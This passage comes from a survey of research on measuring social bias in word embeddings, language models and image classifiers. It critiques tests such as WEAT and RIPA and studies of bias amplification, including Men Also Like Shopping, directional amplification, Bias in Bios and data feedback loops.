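The 2016 draft also compares the vectors with official statistics. For a single word, the team divided s by the standard deviation of that word's cosines with all the attribute words. They computed this score for 50 occupations, using words such as "female", "she" and "daughter" against their male counterparts. The score's correlation with women's share of each occupation in US labour statistics was 0.90. For 50 first names that both women and men have, such as Kelly and Jesse, its correlation with the share of people with each name who were women in the 1990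 census was 0.84.

These correlations are strong evidence that word vectors contain accurate information about gender. They can't show whether the vectors exaggerate it, because doubling every score would leave a correlation unchanged. The test also included only some occupations, because the vectors covered only single words. The team shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and left out jobs they couldn't shorten this way.

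The team found stereotypes and facts by the same method, and from this they argue that no algorithm can identify prejudice from text alone. They define prejudice as bias with harmful consequences, and say the harm depends on society and on how people use the system. They also propose that researchers who study human prejudice first check whether exposure to ordinary language is enough to explain it.

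That proposal claims more than the test can show. The vectors match people's associations, but language could have shaped the associations, the associations could have shaped the language, or both could reflect who does which job. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) adds that the scores mix explicit and implicit bias. An author who openly argues that women belong at home and one who merely mentions wives in kitchens move the vectors in the same direction.

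### Other decades, languages and corpora

In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg and colleagues tested whether embedding scores change as society does by comparing vectors trained on a century of American text with census data. Changes in the vectors closely followed changes in the population and in who did which jobs. The researchers could also detect the women's movement of the 1960s in the vectors.

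This is better evidence than a match at one date, which could come from some lasting property of the words. But the text is not a consistent record of society's opinions over the century, because the people who published in 1910 came from different parts of society than those who published in 1990. The match also concerns only the direction and timing of change, so it doesn't show whether the vectors exaggerate the associations in the text.

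Other researchers varied the source of the text. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) reports similar gender patterns in vectors from Wikipedia, the web, Twitter and Google News. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* (2023) extends the test to 82 languages in Wikipedia and 75 in a web crawl, using translations of the career, mathematics and science lists. Its title gives the main finding. Translation makes the comparison less exact, because a translated word may be rarer than the English one or have other meanings.

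### Name groups that nobody chose in advance

Researchers who write their own lists can only find the biases they think of. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, designed an algorithm that finds both the groups and the associations. It works in four steps:

1. It takes first names from US Social Security records, removes those with other common uses, such as "May" and "Virginia", and sorts the rest into 12 clusters by vector similarity.
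2. It sorts the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 categories, such as food, sport and occupations.
3. Within each category, it finds the three words most closely associated with each group of names.
4. It rotates the name vectors at random relative to the word vectors 10,000 times and repeats the selection each time. An association counts as significant only if random rotations seldom produce one as strong.

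The last step is necessary because an algorithm that picks the closest words will always return some words. The team also limited the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

The algorithm was not given anyone's gender, race or age, yet the clusters of names differed in all three. These are four of the twelve clusters from the Google News vectors, with the words that the algorithm selected from the occupations category.

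| Typical names | Average share female | Average birth year | Associated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amanda, Renee, Lynnea | 98% | 1983 | hostess, cheerleader, dietitian |
| Janice, Jeanette, Lenna | 98% | 1968 | registered nurse, homemaker, chairwoman |
| Kamal, Nailah, Kya | 65% | 1991 | shopkeeper, villager, cricketer |
| Keith, Gabe, Alfred | 4% | 1976 | pitchman, retired, pundit |

Amanda and Janice are both women's names but have different associations, and a test that pools all women's names would average out the difference. The algorithm also found much more offensive associations, linking one mostly male group, in which an estimated 32% of people were Black, with "aggravated robbery", and a mostly Hispanic group with "illegal immigrant".

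To check whether people would recognize the associations as stereotypes, the team showed US crowd workers the word triples and asked which group of names society would match with each. The workers chose from about eight groups on average. Their most common choice agreed with the algorithm 65% of the time, compared with roughly 12% for random guessing. Agreement was 72% for the Google News vectors and 80% for a set called fastText, but only 48% for GloVe, which had the largest number of statistically significant associations (442). Such associations are therefore not always familiar stereotypes. Only the 37% of workers who could place most of a sample of names took part in this stage, so the agreement rates apply to people who knew the names well.

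Swinger and colleagues also ran the algorithm on the vectors from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender direction. The names still formed strongly gendered clusters, but the most gendered clusters had far fewer significant associations with words. Removing the gender direction therefore weakened the links between names and words but left the groupings that Gonen and Goldberg found.

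Deleting names from a document may not do much to prevent bias. In the Google News vectors, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback", a position in American football, while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". A program could therefore infer something about gender or race from an applicant's college sport. Swinger and colleagues checked 2,713 combinations of this kind and found that 99% followed the same pattern. This high share is less surprising because the algorithm had chosen all these words for their closeness to the same groups of names.

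The method still depends on which groups have distinctive names. It found no Asian-American cluster among first names, but it did find one among surnames.

### Does the test overestimate bias?

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the WEAT systematically overestimates bias. They define a word as unbiased with respect to "male" and "female" if the statistic that the embedding method learns, such as PMI, has the same value when the word is paired with either one. In an embedding that reproduces those statistics perfectly, the word has the same dot product with the vectors for "male" and "female".

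But the WEAT uses cosines, which also depend on the lengths of the vectors, and more frequent words have longer vectors. Suppose an unbiased word's vector has length 1 and a dot product of 0.6 with the vectors for both "male" and "female". If the "male" vector has length 3 and the "female" vector has length 2, the cosines are 0.2 and 0.3, so the word appears to lean female. The two cosines are equal only if "male" and "female" are equally frequent.

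Ethayarajh and colleagues expect little trouble with gender, because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most corpora. But Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, found male pronouns in 16.3 million Wikipedia sentences and female pronouns in 4.8 million. In the mathematics test, three of the eight male words and three of the eight female words are pronouns.

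This argument shows that the test can report an association where none exists, but not that it generally overestimates associations. The same distortion can hide a real association. A word whose dot products are 0.9 with "male" and 0.6 with "female" truly leans male, but if the vectors for "male" and "female" have lengths of 3 and 2, both cosines are 0.3.

A further proof shows that if each group contains only one word, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the difference. For "dog" and "cat", a test statistic of 0.001 and one of 0.063 both gave an effect size of 2. A researcher can therefore choose attribute words to get a desired result. For example, "door" is more male than "curtain" when the attributes are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when the attributes are "woman" and "man".

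Ethayarajh and colleagues call these results highly significant, with p-values of 0. But there are only two ways to assign two words to two groups, and the formula counts only those that score higher than the observed one, so the p-value must be 0 or 0.5 whatever the words. The example is a good warning about tiny word lists, but it is weak evidence about a test with eight names on each side. The insensitivity to the size of the difference remains a problem for lists of any length.

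### Do embeddings exaggerate their corpus?

To compare vectors with text, Ethayarajh and colleagues needed a measure that has the same meaning in both. Their relational inner product association, or RIPA, is the dot product of a word's vector with a gender direction of length 1. It resembles the projection that Bolukbasi and colleagues used, except that the word's vector keeps its original length. For a direction defined by one pair, x and y, and an embedding that reproduces its corpus perfectly,

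RIPA(w) = K × log [ p(w | x) / p(w | y) ]

The logarithm is the PMI gender score for a single pair of words, and K depends on the pair and the model but not on w. The team could therefore predict a word's score from word counts and compare it with the score in the vectors. They did this for skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, averaging over ten pairs such as woman–man and Mary–John. Negative scores indicate a female association, and the group figures are averages of absolute values.

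| Word or group | In the corpus | In the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 200 randomly chosen neutral words | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| 68 stereotyped words | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 164 words gendered by definition | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |

On average, neutral words did not become more gendered, while the scores of stereotyped words rose by 78%. The score for "nurse" rose more than fivefold. "Doctor" moved in the opposite direction, and "architect" changed from slightly female to male.

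This is direct evidence of bias amplification relative to the training corpus. The calculation relies on estimated constants, but an error in them would have inflated the neutral words in the same proportion. The choice of stereotyped words is a bigger concern. The team took them from the analogies of Bolukbasi and colleagues, who had found them by searching another word2vec embedding for strongly gendered pairs. Words that are strongly gendered in one such embedding are likely to be so in another, so the average of 78% may not hold for stereotyped words chosen another way.

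Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the increase to shared neighbours, which are words that appear near both "nurse" and "she". In a compressed set of vectors, shared neighbours bring the two words closer together than their direct co-occurrence would. The corpus score counts only direct co-occurrence, so a measure that also counted shared neighbours in the text might show less amplification, or none.

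The same mathematics gives the conditions under which removing a gender direction is equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus. The embedding method learns one vector for each word as a target and another for it as a neighbour, and the dot product of the two kinds reproduces the co-occurrence statistic. If the neighbour vectors are all scaled copies of the target vectors, then a word has equal statistics with "man" and "woman" exactly when its vector is at right angles to the difference between theirs. Projection produces that right angle. The equivalence requires that:

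- the vectors reproduce the statistics without error;
- nobody has rescaled them to length 1;
- the projection removes every direction that the differences between the chosen pairs span, instead of one summary direction.

The 2016 method did not meet the last two conditions. The guarantee also covers only the chosen pairs, so a word that is neutral between "man" and "woman" may still lean towards "policewoman". Real vectors do not meet the first condition either. The gap between −0.190 and −1.047 for "nurse" is a failure to reproduce the corpus, so on average the theorem fits stereotyped words, which most need correcting, less well than neutral ones.

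### Models whose vectors depend on the sentence

ELMo, BERT, GPT and GPT-2, all from 2018 and 2019, give a word a different vector in each sentence, so a tester must first choose a sentence. May and colleagues used bland ones such as "Alice is here" and took one vector for the whole sentence. Tan and Celis also tried the vector for the name itself. These are their effect sizes for men's and women's names with career and family words. GloVe scored 1.81 on the same test.

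| Model | Vector for the sentence | Vector for the name |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | −0.38 | −0.10 |
| BERT, base | −0.74 | 0.67 |
| BERT, large | −0.57 | −0.04 |
| GPT | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2, 345 million parameters | 0.25 | −0.26 |

For the base version of BERT, the direction of the apparent stereotype depends on which vector the tester uses. Across all their gender tests, Tan and Celis found significant results in 73% of cases for GloVe, but only 3% for ELMo and 35% for GPT, the highest of the newer models. Their race tests produced significant results more often, in up to 58% of cases for BERT. They caution that a non-significant result doesn't prove there is no bias.

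They also report that every significant effect was in the stereotypical direction, but their one-sided p-value guarantees this. Any negative statistic has a p-value of at least 0.5, since reversing the two groups gives a larger statistic. For example, GloVe has an effect size of −1.31 for men's and women's names with pleasant words, which means that women's names are closer to the pleasant words, but the test can't class this large effect as significant.

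Tan and Celis suggest that each model's bias follows that of its training corpus. In their test of names with occupations, effects were larger in BERT than in GPT-2, and larger in GPT-2 than in GPT. They rank the corpora in the same order, with Wikipedia as the most gendered, by how often pronouns and stereotyped occupations appear in the same sentence. But that frequency mostly reflects how often a corpus mentions occupations, and their own counts allow a better comparison.

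| Corpus | Male-typed jobs, "he" rate ÷ "she" rate | Female-typed jobs, "he" rate ÷ "she" rate | First ratio ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.72 | 1.00 | 1.7 |
| BooksCorpus | 1.59 | 0.86 | 1.9 |
| WebText sample | 1.52 | 0.65 | 2.3 |
| Billion Word | 1.60 | 0.67 | 2.4 |

In the last column, which measures association imbalance, Wikipedia ranks lowest and the Billion Word corpus highest. Yet ELMo, which learned from the Billion Word corpus, had the lowest score of any model (−0.27). The suggested link between corpus and model therefore depends on how one measures the corpus. The counts do show that the Billion Word corpus has an association imbalance as well as a surplus of male pronouns, a point Zhao and colleagues left open.

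One response to these unstable results was to measure the model's probabilities instead of its vectors. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) does this with sentences such as "T likes A", where T is a gender word and A is an attribute from the association tests. Probabilities are closer than vectors to what a language model does when people use it. Later tests of chat models look only at the output.

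### Chat models that reject stereotypes

Developers train chat models to avoid prejudiced answers, and they rarely give outsiders access to the models' vectors. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first asked GPT-4 direct questions. When a question about a social group lacked the necessary information, GPT-4 correctly declined to guess 98% of the time. It also overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

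The team then gave eight models a list of words in random order and asked them to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each word. The score is the share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype, plus the share of Ben's words that do, minus 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association. In one version with "girl" and "boy", GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to each. Five of the girl's were humanities or arts and five of the boy's were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

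On average, the models showed the expected association for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The associations of gender with career, science and power were moderate, while those for race were stronger. In one case, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". Larger models tended to have higher bias scores.

The instructions force a choice for every word, and no model refused. A model that links "salary" with Ben only slightly more than with Julia may therefore still write "Ben" nearly every time. A program that always picks the likelier pronoun exaggerates a majority in the same way. A high score shows that a preference is consistent, but it is little evidence of how strong the preference is. It also can't show whether a model amplified a bias in its training data, because the team had no access to that data.

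Bai and colleagues also tested GPT-4's decisions by having it write profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then assign one to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. Across the stereotypes, raising the word score from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of a stereotypical decision by 2.68, which would turn an even chance into 73%.

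That link is probably weaker in practice. To pair the two measurements, the team put both tasks in one prompt, so GPT-4 could see its own word choices when it made the decision. The workshops also closely matched the word lists, as the paper acknowledges. GPT-4 was less biased when it considered one person at a time, agreeing 91% of the time that female students should study science and 100% of the time that they should study the humanities.

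Newer models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call reasoning. Apsel and Jones ran the word test on 15 of the stereotypes with and without reasoning, and averaged the scores.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 (OpenAI) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
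| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Gendered names with career and family words had the second-largest drop of the 15 stereotypes. The comparison is cleanest for Claude and Gemini, where the researchers changed only a setting. For OpenAI they had to compare two different models, and for Llama they added an instruction to think step by step.

Apsel and Jones also tested neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, as "cause" often comes before "damage", and found that reasoning did not similarly weaken those associations. The models that improved had probably learned to recognize a stereotype and avoid it when they could reason through the task. If so, Claude still associates Ben with "management", and whether a test detects this depends on the reasoning setting.

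## Measuring amplification beyond the training data, from 2017

To test whether a model amplifies a bias in its training data, a researcher has to measure the bias in the data and in the model's output in the same units. This is difficult with word vectors, because a cosine similarity can't be compared directly with a share of the training text, and impossible with a chat model whose training data outsiders cannot see. It is much easier with labelled images, because people label the training images and the model labels new ones from the same list of terms, so the researcher can count both sets of labels. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) made this comparison for models that predict several related labels at once, and found that they amplified gender bias.

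### Women and men in labelled images

The team studied two tasks. In the first, a model names the activity in a photograph and the people and things involved, such as cooking, a woman and a spatula. The photographs came from the imSitu collection, from which the team kept 212 activities that people perform. In the second, a model lists which of 66 objects appear in a photograph and gives the person's gender. These photographs came from the COCO collection, whose object labels do not distinguish women from men, so the team took the gender from captions that people had written for each image.

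Both models choose all the labels for an image together, so the activity "cooking" can raise the score of "spatula" when the visual evidence for a spatula is weak. "Cooking" can raise the score of "woman" in the same way.

The bias score of an activity or object o for a gender g is that gender's share of the images:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / [c(o, woman) + c(o, man)]

Here c(o, g) is the number of images with both labels. For each activity or object, the team took the gender with more than half of the training images and compared its share in the predictions with its share in the training data:

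mean amplification = (1 / |O|) × Σ [b(o, g) in predictions − b(o, g) in training data]

The sum runs over all the activities or objects, and |O| is their number. Men were 33% of cooks in the training images but 16% in the predictions for new images. Women's share rose from about 67% to 84%, which adds 0.17 to the sum.

The often-quoted rise from 33% to 68% describes the same change as a gap between women's and men's shares. The gap was about 33 points in the training data (67% women, 33% men) and 68 points in the predictions (84% women, 16% men). The figures do not mean that the model doubled women's share of cooks. Women outnumbered men two to one in the training data and about five to one in the predictions.

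| | Activities (imSitu) | Objects (COCO) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaned towards men in the training data | 64.6% | 86.6% |
| Showed amplification | 45.75% | 65.67% |
| Mean amplification | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| Mean amplification where one gender had over 70% | 0.072 | 0.081 |

The paper's table of results gives 0.032 for objects instead of 0.036. Amplification was larger where the training data were already strongly skewed. In the training data, 87.8% of people tuning something were men, and the model labelled every person tuning something as a man. But a mild skew could also grow. Men's share of people serving fell from 40.2% in the training data to 12.2% in the model's predictions.

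Many activities shifted in the opposite direction to the average. About 97 of the 212 activities showed amplification, but 154 ended up more than 5 points from their training ratio, so at least 57 must have shifted away from the majority gender. The mean was still positive because the shifts towards the majority were larger in total.

The team then corrected the predictions without retraining the models. They required the gender ratio for each activity or object to stay within 5 points of its training ratio across all the new images. Their program labels the images, finds the ratios that break this limit, lowers the scores of combinations it predicts too often, such as a woman cooking, and labels the images again. It repeats this up to 100 times. On the test images, mean amplification fell from 0.042 to 0.025 for activities and from 0.040 to 0.021 for objects, while accuracy fell by less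 than 0.2 points. For cooking, men's share rose only from 16% to 20%. The method also needs a large batch of images, because a gender ratio can only be measured across many images.

### Choosing the likelier label

If 66 of 100 cooks are women and the photographs are too dark to show anyone's gender, a program that always chooses the more likely label will classify all 100 cooks as women, while one that picks labels at random in the same proportions will classify about 66 as women.

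Developers of classifiers normally prefer the first program because it is more accurate. It labels 66 of the 100 cooks correctly. The second is right when a woman happens to get the label "woman" or a man the label "man", so its expected accuracy is 0.66² + 0.34² ≈ 55%.

Some real photographs are clear and others are not. If the model recognized gender perfectly in 47% of the cooking images and chose "woman" in the remaining 53%, women's share would rise from 66% to 84%, the figure Zhao and colleagues observed. Their model may not have worked this way, but the calculation shows that choosing the likelier label in unclear cases could alone produce a change of that size.

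Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) proved in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* that some amplification of this kind can't be avoided without losing accuracy. They considered two classes whose features follow bell curves with the same spread. For the most accurate possible classifier, the amplification depends only on the majority's share and on how far apart the classes are. With a 66% majority, their formula gives the following results.

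| Distance between the class averages, in standard deviations | Share of predictions for the majority |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1 | 77% |
| 2 | 69% |

The classifier relies more on the majority's share when the features are less informative. If the two classes are equally common, the best classifier does not amplify bias.

Leino and colleagues also found a source of amplification that developers can avoid. When there is too little training data, gradient descent, the usual training method, gives too much weight to slightly informative features. If more of these weak features point towards one class than the other, the model predicts that class too often, even when both are equally common in the data. The researchers removed such features from a network that labelled celebrities' faces as "attractive" or not, which eliminated 95% of the bias in its predictions. Across their experiments,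 this kind of correction did not reduce accuracy.

### Amplification in the probabilities

If amplification came only from picking the likelier label, the model's probabilities would still match the training data. Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, tested this on the imSitu activities. They added up the probabilities instead of counting one label per image, so an image with a 60% probability of "woman" and 40% of "man" counted as 0.6 of a woman and 0.4 of a man.

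Mean amplification was 0.032 in the probabilities and 0.097 in the top labels. The amplification in the probabilities surprised the team, because training rewards a model for probabilities that fit the data. The top-label figure is about twice what Zhao and colleagues reported with the same formula and image collection, which suggests that the size of the effect varies between trained models.

The team then replaced the probabilities with the closest set that kept every activity near its training ratio. This reduced amplification to −0.005 in the probabilities, but only to 0.067 in the top labels. The correction removed about a third of the amplification in the top labels, and the rest probably came from having to choose a single label.

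Jia and colleagues suspect that the probabilities amplified the bias because the model overfitted, meaning it learned accidental details of its training images. As it overfitted, its probabilities became more extreme. The researchers did not test this explanation directly and describe the cause as an open question.

Sampling can also amplify bias, because some programs that choose words at random do not follow the model's probabilities. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, studied diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. At each step, the default program for one such model, LLaDA, draws a token for every blank but keeps only the draws with the highest probabilities. If "he" has a probability of 60% and "she" 40%, the program is less likely to keep a drawn "she" than a drawn "he". The team estimates that this multiplies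 the odds of the more likely option by about 2.3, which would lower the chance of "she" from 40% to 22%.

They compared the stories LLaDA wrote about 60 occupations with the probabilities the model gave before filling any blanks. The slope was 1.80 in log-odds, where 1 would mean that the stories followed the probabilities. The model gave a 66% probability that a manager would be a woman. The slope alone would raise that to 77%, but the default program wrote a female manager in only 21% of stories.

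Favouring the likelier option cannot explain this reversal, but Che and colleagues identify a second effect, which comes from the order in which words are filled in. These models fill in the most certain words first, and the resulting text tends to suit a male character before any pronoun appears. For occupations where the probabilities were nearly even, men's share of the characters rose from 55% when LLaDA filled one blank per step to 80% when it filled four. Choosing the pronoun first, according to the original probabilities, avoided both effects.

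These figures show that two programs can produce different gender ratios from the same model. They do not measure whether LLaDA exaggerates the gender skew in its training text, because their reference point is the model's own probabilities. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) reports that in image generators, too, sampling settings alone could reduce or amplify a bias.

### A directional measure

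The 2017 formula can score strong amplification as a reduction in bias. *Directional Bias Amplification*, by Wang and Russakovsky, shows this with small invented data sets. In one, 30 of 90 men and 20 of 30 women are painting. (The paper doesn't name the task in this example.) Men make up 60% of the painters, so painting counts as a male activity under the formula, even though women are twice as likely to paint. A model that labels every woman as painting and every man as not painting exaggerates this difference as much as possible. But men's share of the predicted painters falls from 60% to zero, so the formula gives −0.6.

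The formula has failed to separate representation imbalance from association imbalance, as with ovens in the COCO images. Men made up 56% of the people pictured with ovens, but the whole collection had about 2.5 times as many men as women, so ovens were associated with women. The model strengthened that association, but the formula gave an amplification of −0.10.

The formula can also give different scores to equally biased models. Suppose that 40 of 50 women and 10 of 50 men are painting, and that two models each make ten mistakes, all in the stereotyped direction. The first misses all ten male painters, so women's share of predicted painters rises from 80% to 100%, for a score of 0.2. The second wrongly labels the ten women who are not painting as painters, so women's share rises only to 83%, for a score of 0.033.

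Finally, the formula does not show whether a person's gender affects the predicted task or the task affects the predicted gender. In COCO, men's share of people with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. The error was in the gender predictions, since the model labelled 78% of the people with keyboards as men, when 70% were. It predicted a keyboard in only 0.20% of the images of men, when the true figure was 0.32%.

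Wang and Russakovsky's measure corrects these faults:

directional amplification = (1 / (|A| |T|)) × Σ (s × Δ)

The sum runs over every combination of a group and a task, and |A| and |T| are the numbers of groups and tasks. The sign s is 1 if the group and task occur together more often than chance would predict, and −1 otherwise. The change Δ has two versions:

- From group to task, it is P(predicted task | group) − P(task | group).
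- From task to group, it is P(predicted group | task) − P(group | task).

In the example with 90 men, the predicted rate of painting rises from two-thirds to 1 for women and falls from one-third to 0 for men. Both changes strengthen the association, so each counts as +0.33, and the group-to-task score is 0.33. The two models with ten mistakes each now get the same score, 0.1.

Wang and Russakovsky trained a model on COCO five times and measured amplification in both directions. Amplification from gender to objects was 0.0009, with a margin of error of 0.0017, which is indistinguishable from zero. Amplification from objects to gender was 0.0267, and it rose to 0.0491 when they blacked out the people so that the model had to predict gender from the surroundings. A developer who does not need gender labels can eliminate amplification from objects to gender by not predicting gender. Later measures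 also distinguish the two directions, including those in *DPA* (2024) for classifiers and *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) for image captions.

The paper also gives a simpler explanation for much of the 2017 result on objects. The COCO model labelled 75.6% of people as men, although only 71.2% were. This error raised men's share for many objects at once, which counted as amplification because most objects already appeared more often with men than with women. Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the threshold for the label "man" until the overall proportion was right. Amplification by the 2017 formula then fell from 0.040 to 0.001, compared with 0.021 under the original correction.

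The COCO figure is therefore weak evidence that the model strengthened associations between particular objects and genders. The imSitu evidence is stronger. *Data Feedback Loops* reports that female-dominated activities became more female in a model's predictions and male-dominated ones more male. An overall preference for one gender could not explain both shifts.

For tasks with no correct answer, measured amplification also depends on the chosen reference point. Wang and Russakovsky had a BERT-based language model fill in missing words in sentences about occupations. In the occupation-to-pronoun direction, amplification for the same outputs was 0.137 relative to an equal split between "he" and "she", 0.037 relative to Wikipedia and −0.125 relative to US labour statistics.

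Even with a fixed reference point, amplification can vary between training runs that differ only in their random starting values. Such runs tend to reach similar accuracy but different fairness scores. In experiments on face photographs, the variation was too large to tell which of three network designs amplified bias most. Wang and Russakovsky found that 25 of the 48 fairness papers they checked reported a fairness score without a margin of error.

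### Conditions that strengthen amplification

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall and colleagues used the directional measure in controlled experiments. They sorted pictures of clothes, animals and other things into two arbitrary classes, then created two groups by inverting some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative. Inversion is unrelated to what a picture shows, so the researchers could set its association with each class exactly. In one setting, they inverted 20% of the pictures in one class and 80% in the other. They then measured how much inversion affected the predicted class.

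Models did not amplify when inversion was unrelated to class, because there was no association to strengthen. Between that point and a perfect association, they consistently did. As in the 2017 study, amplification generally grew with the skew in the data, until the skew was nearly complete and had little room to grow. Other conditions had less simple effects:

- **Capacity.** Amplification was lowest for medium-sized models. The researchers think that small models relied on inversion because it was easy to detect, while large ones could use it as an extra clue to make their predictions more confident.
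- **Accuracy.** Larger models were more accurate throughout the range tested, even where amplification rose. The amount of regularization (a penalty that keeps a model simple) that gave the best accuracy was also smaller than the amount that gave the least amplification.
- **Overconfidence.** A model is overconfident if, for example, fewer than 90% of its predictions made with 90% confidence are correct. Among the larger models, overconfidence and amplification rose together, but among the smallest ones, amplification fell as overconfidence rose.
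- **Training data.** Beyond a certain point, more data reduced amplification. Very small training sets also produced little, probably because the models had not learned the association in the first place.

How easily the model could recognize the group had the clearest effect on amplification. Amplification was strongest early in training, when the models had learned to detect inversion but not yet the contents of the pictures. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the model had to predict inversion and the contents defined the group, the models dampened the bias early in training instead. In another experiment, they blended a picture that showed the class with one that showed the group. Models dampened the bias when the group picture was faint and amplified it when it was dominant.

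This last finding may matter for text, where a pronoun or first name is often easier to detect than evidence of someone's occupation. But the experiments used only images with two classes and two artificial groups, and the researchers caution that language models need separate study.

Later work has found mixed effects of model size. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) trained image generators on handwritten digits, 90% sixes and 10% nines. The shallowest model nearly reproduced these proportions, while deeper ones produced too many sixes. Adding parameters without adding depth did not have this effect.

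Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, derived the effect of size mathematically for a simplified, linear model. They define bias as the difference between two groups' prediction errors. Their measure of amplification is

amplification = error gap with one shared model / error gap with a separate model for each group

A value above 1 means that training on both groups together widens the gap. In one set of experiments, the value was generally above 1 for models with more parameters than training examples and below 1 for models with fewer. With strong regularization or brief training, it was close to 1. Amplification could occur even when the groups were the same size in the training set.

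A shared model can also help the group with worse data. The team coloured handwritten digits red or green and gave wrong labels to 5% of the red ones and 25% of the green ones. Errors differed widely between the two colours when each had its own network. A shared network did about equally well on both, because it could learn from the more reliably labelled red digits.

These results do not contradict the finding that small models amplify bias, because Subramonian and colleagues measure something else. A model can have equal error rates for women and men and still predict "woman" too often for cooks, or match an occupation's overall gender ratio while making more mistakes about one gender.

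### Unequal errors in biographies

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) showed how unequal errors in text classification can worsen an existing imbalance. They collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. Each began with a sentence such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They removed that sentence and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. The simplest classifier used only a list of the words that appeared in the biography.

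They compared the classifiers' true positive rates for women and men, meaning the share of each group in an occupation that a classifier identifies correctly. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The simplest classifier identified 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones. These percentages give the following numbers for every 1,000 surgeons.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
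| Surgeons | 146 | 854 |
| True positive rate | 54.5% | 71% |
| Surgeons identified | 80 | 606 |
| Share of those identified | 11.6% | 88.4% |

A recruiter who relied on the classifier to find surgeons would therefore start with a group that was 11.6% women instead of 14.6%. In general,

women-to-men ratio among those identified = original ratio × (women's true positive rate / men's true positive rate)

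An imbalance grows whenever the less common gender also has the lower true positive rate, as was usually the case across the 28 occupations. The correlation between women's share of an occupation and their advantage in true positive rate was 0.85 for the simplest classifier, 0.86 for one that used word embeddings and 0.82 for a neural network.

This measure differs from the amplification that Zhao and colleagues calculated, because it leaves out false positives, such as a dentist whom the classifier labels a surgeon. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on the automated scoring of English language learners, breaks amplification down into both kinds of error. For any group,

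predicted share − true share = (false positives − false negatives) / size of the group

The classifier missed many female surgeons, but it could also have mislabelled an equal number of other women as surgeons. Women's share of all predicted surgeons might then have stayed the same. This would be little help to a recruiter, since the extra women would not be surgeons.

To see how much the classifiers relied on explicit signs of gender, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies and swapped words such as "he" and "she". Between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed, depending on the classifier. After these edits, the simplest classifier correctly relabelled some women from professor to surgeon or software engineer, and some men from attorney to paralegal.

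Training the classifiers without names and gender words reduced but did not eliminate the gaps between women and men, with almost no effect on accuracy. Their correlation with women's share of the occupation remained between 0.71 and 0.74. A neural network could still predict a person's gender from the remaining words in the biographies 68.2% of the time, against 50% by chance. Without the explicit words, the network that predicted occupations gave more weight to words such as "women" and "husband". The gaps may also reflect real differences in specialization or in how people describe themselves.

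Recent language models still show such gaps on these biographies. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) found that models identified occupations more accurately when the gender people associate with a first name matched the occupation's stereotype. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 on a smaller version of the data and found an overall difference in true positive rates of 6 percentage points. The root mean square across occupations, which keeps positive and negative gaps from cancelling out, was 28.5 points, so an overall average can hide large gaps in individual occupations.

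### When predictions become training data

A small imbalance can grow if each round of predictions determines the data for the next. If recruiters repeatedly applied the same classifier to the surgeons it had already identified, and the true positive rates stayed fixed, women's share would fall from 14.6% to 11.6%, then to 9.2%, reaching 4.4% after five rounds. The less common gender also became steadily rarer in a simulation by De-Arteaga and colleagues, in which the gap in true positive rates could change with women's share.

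*Data Feedback Loops* tested a similar process by retraining models on their own labels. In imSitu activities where 60% to 80% of the people were women, the average was 70%, but the first model predicted women 90% of the time. Each round of retraining added new images, 80% labelled by the model and the rest by people. After 16 rounds, the model predicted women 97% of the time. When people labelled half of the new images, the figure was still 95%.

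The paper derives a limit on the total amplification:

total amplification ≤ [(m + k) / m] × δ

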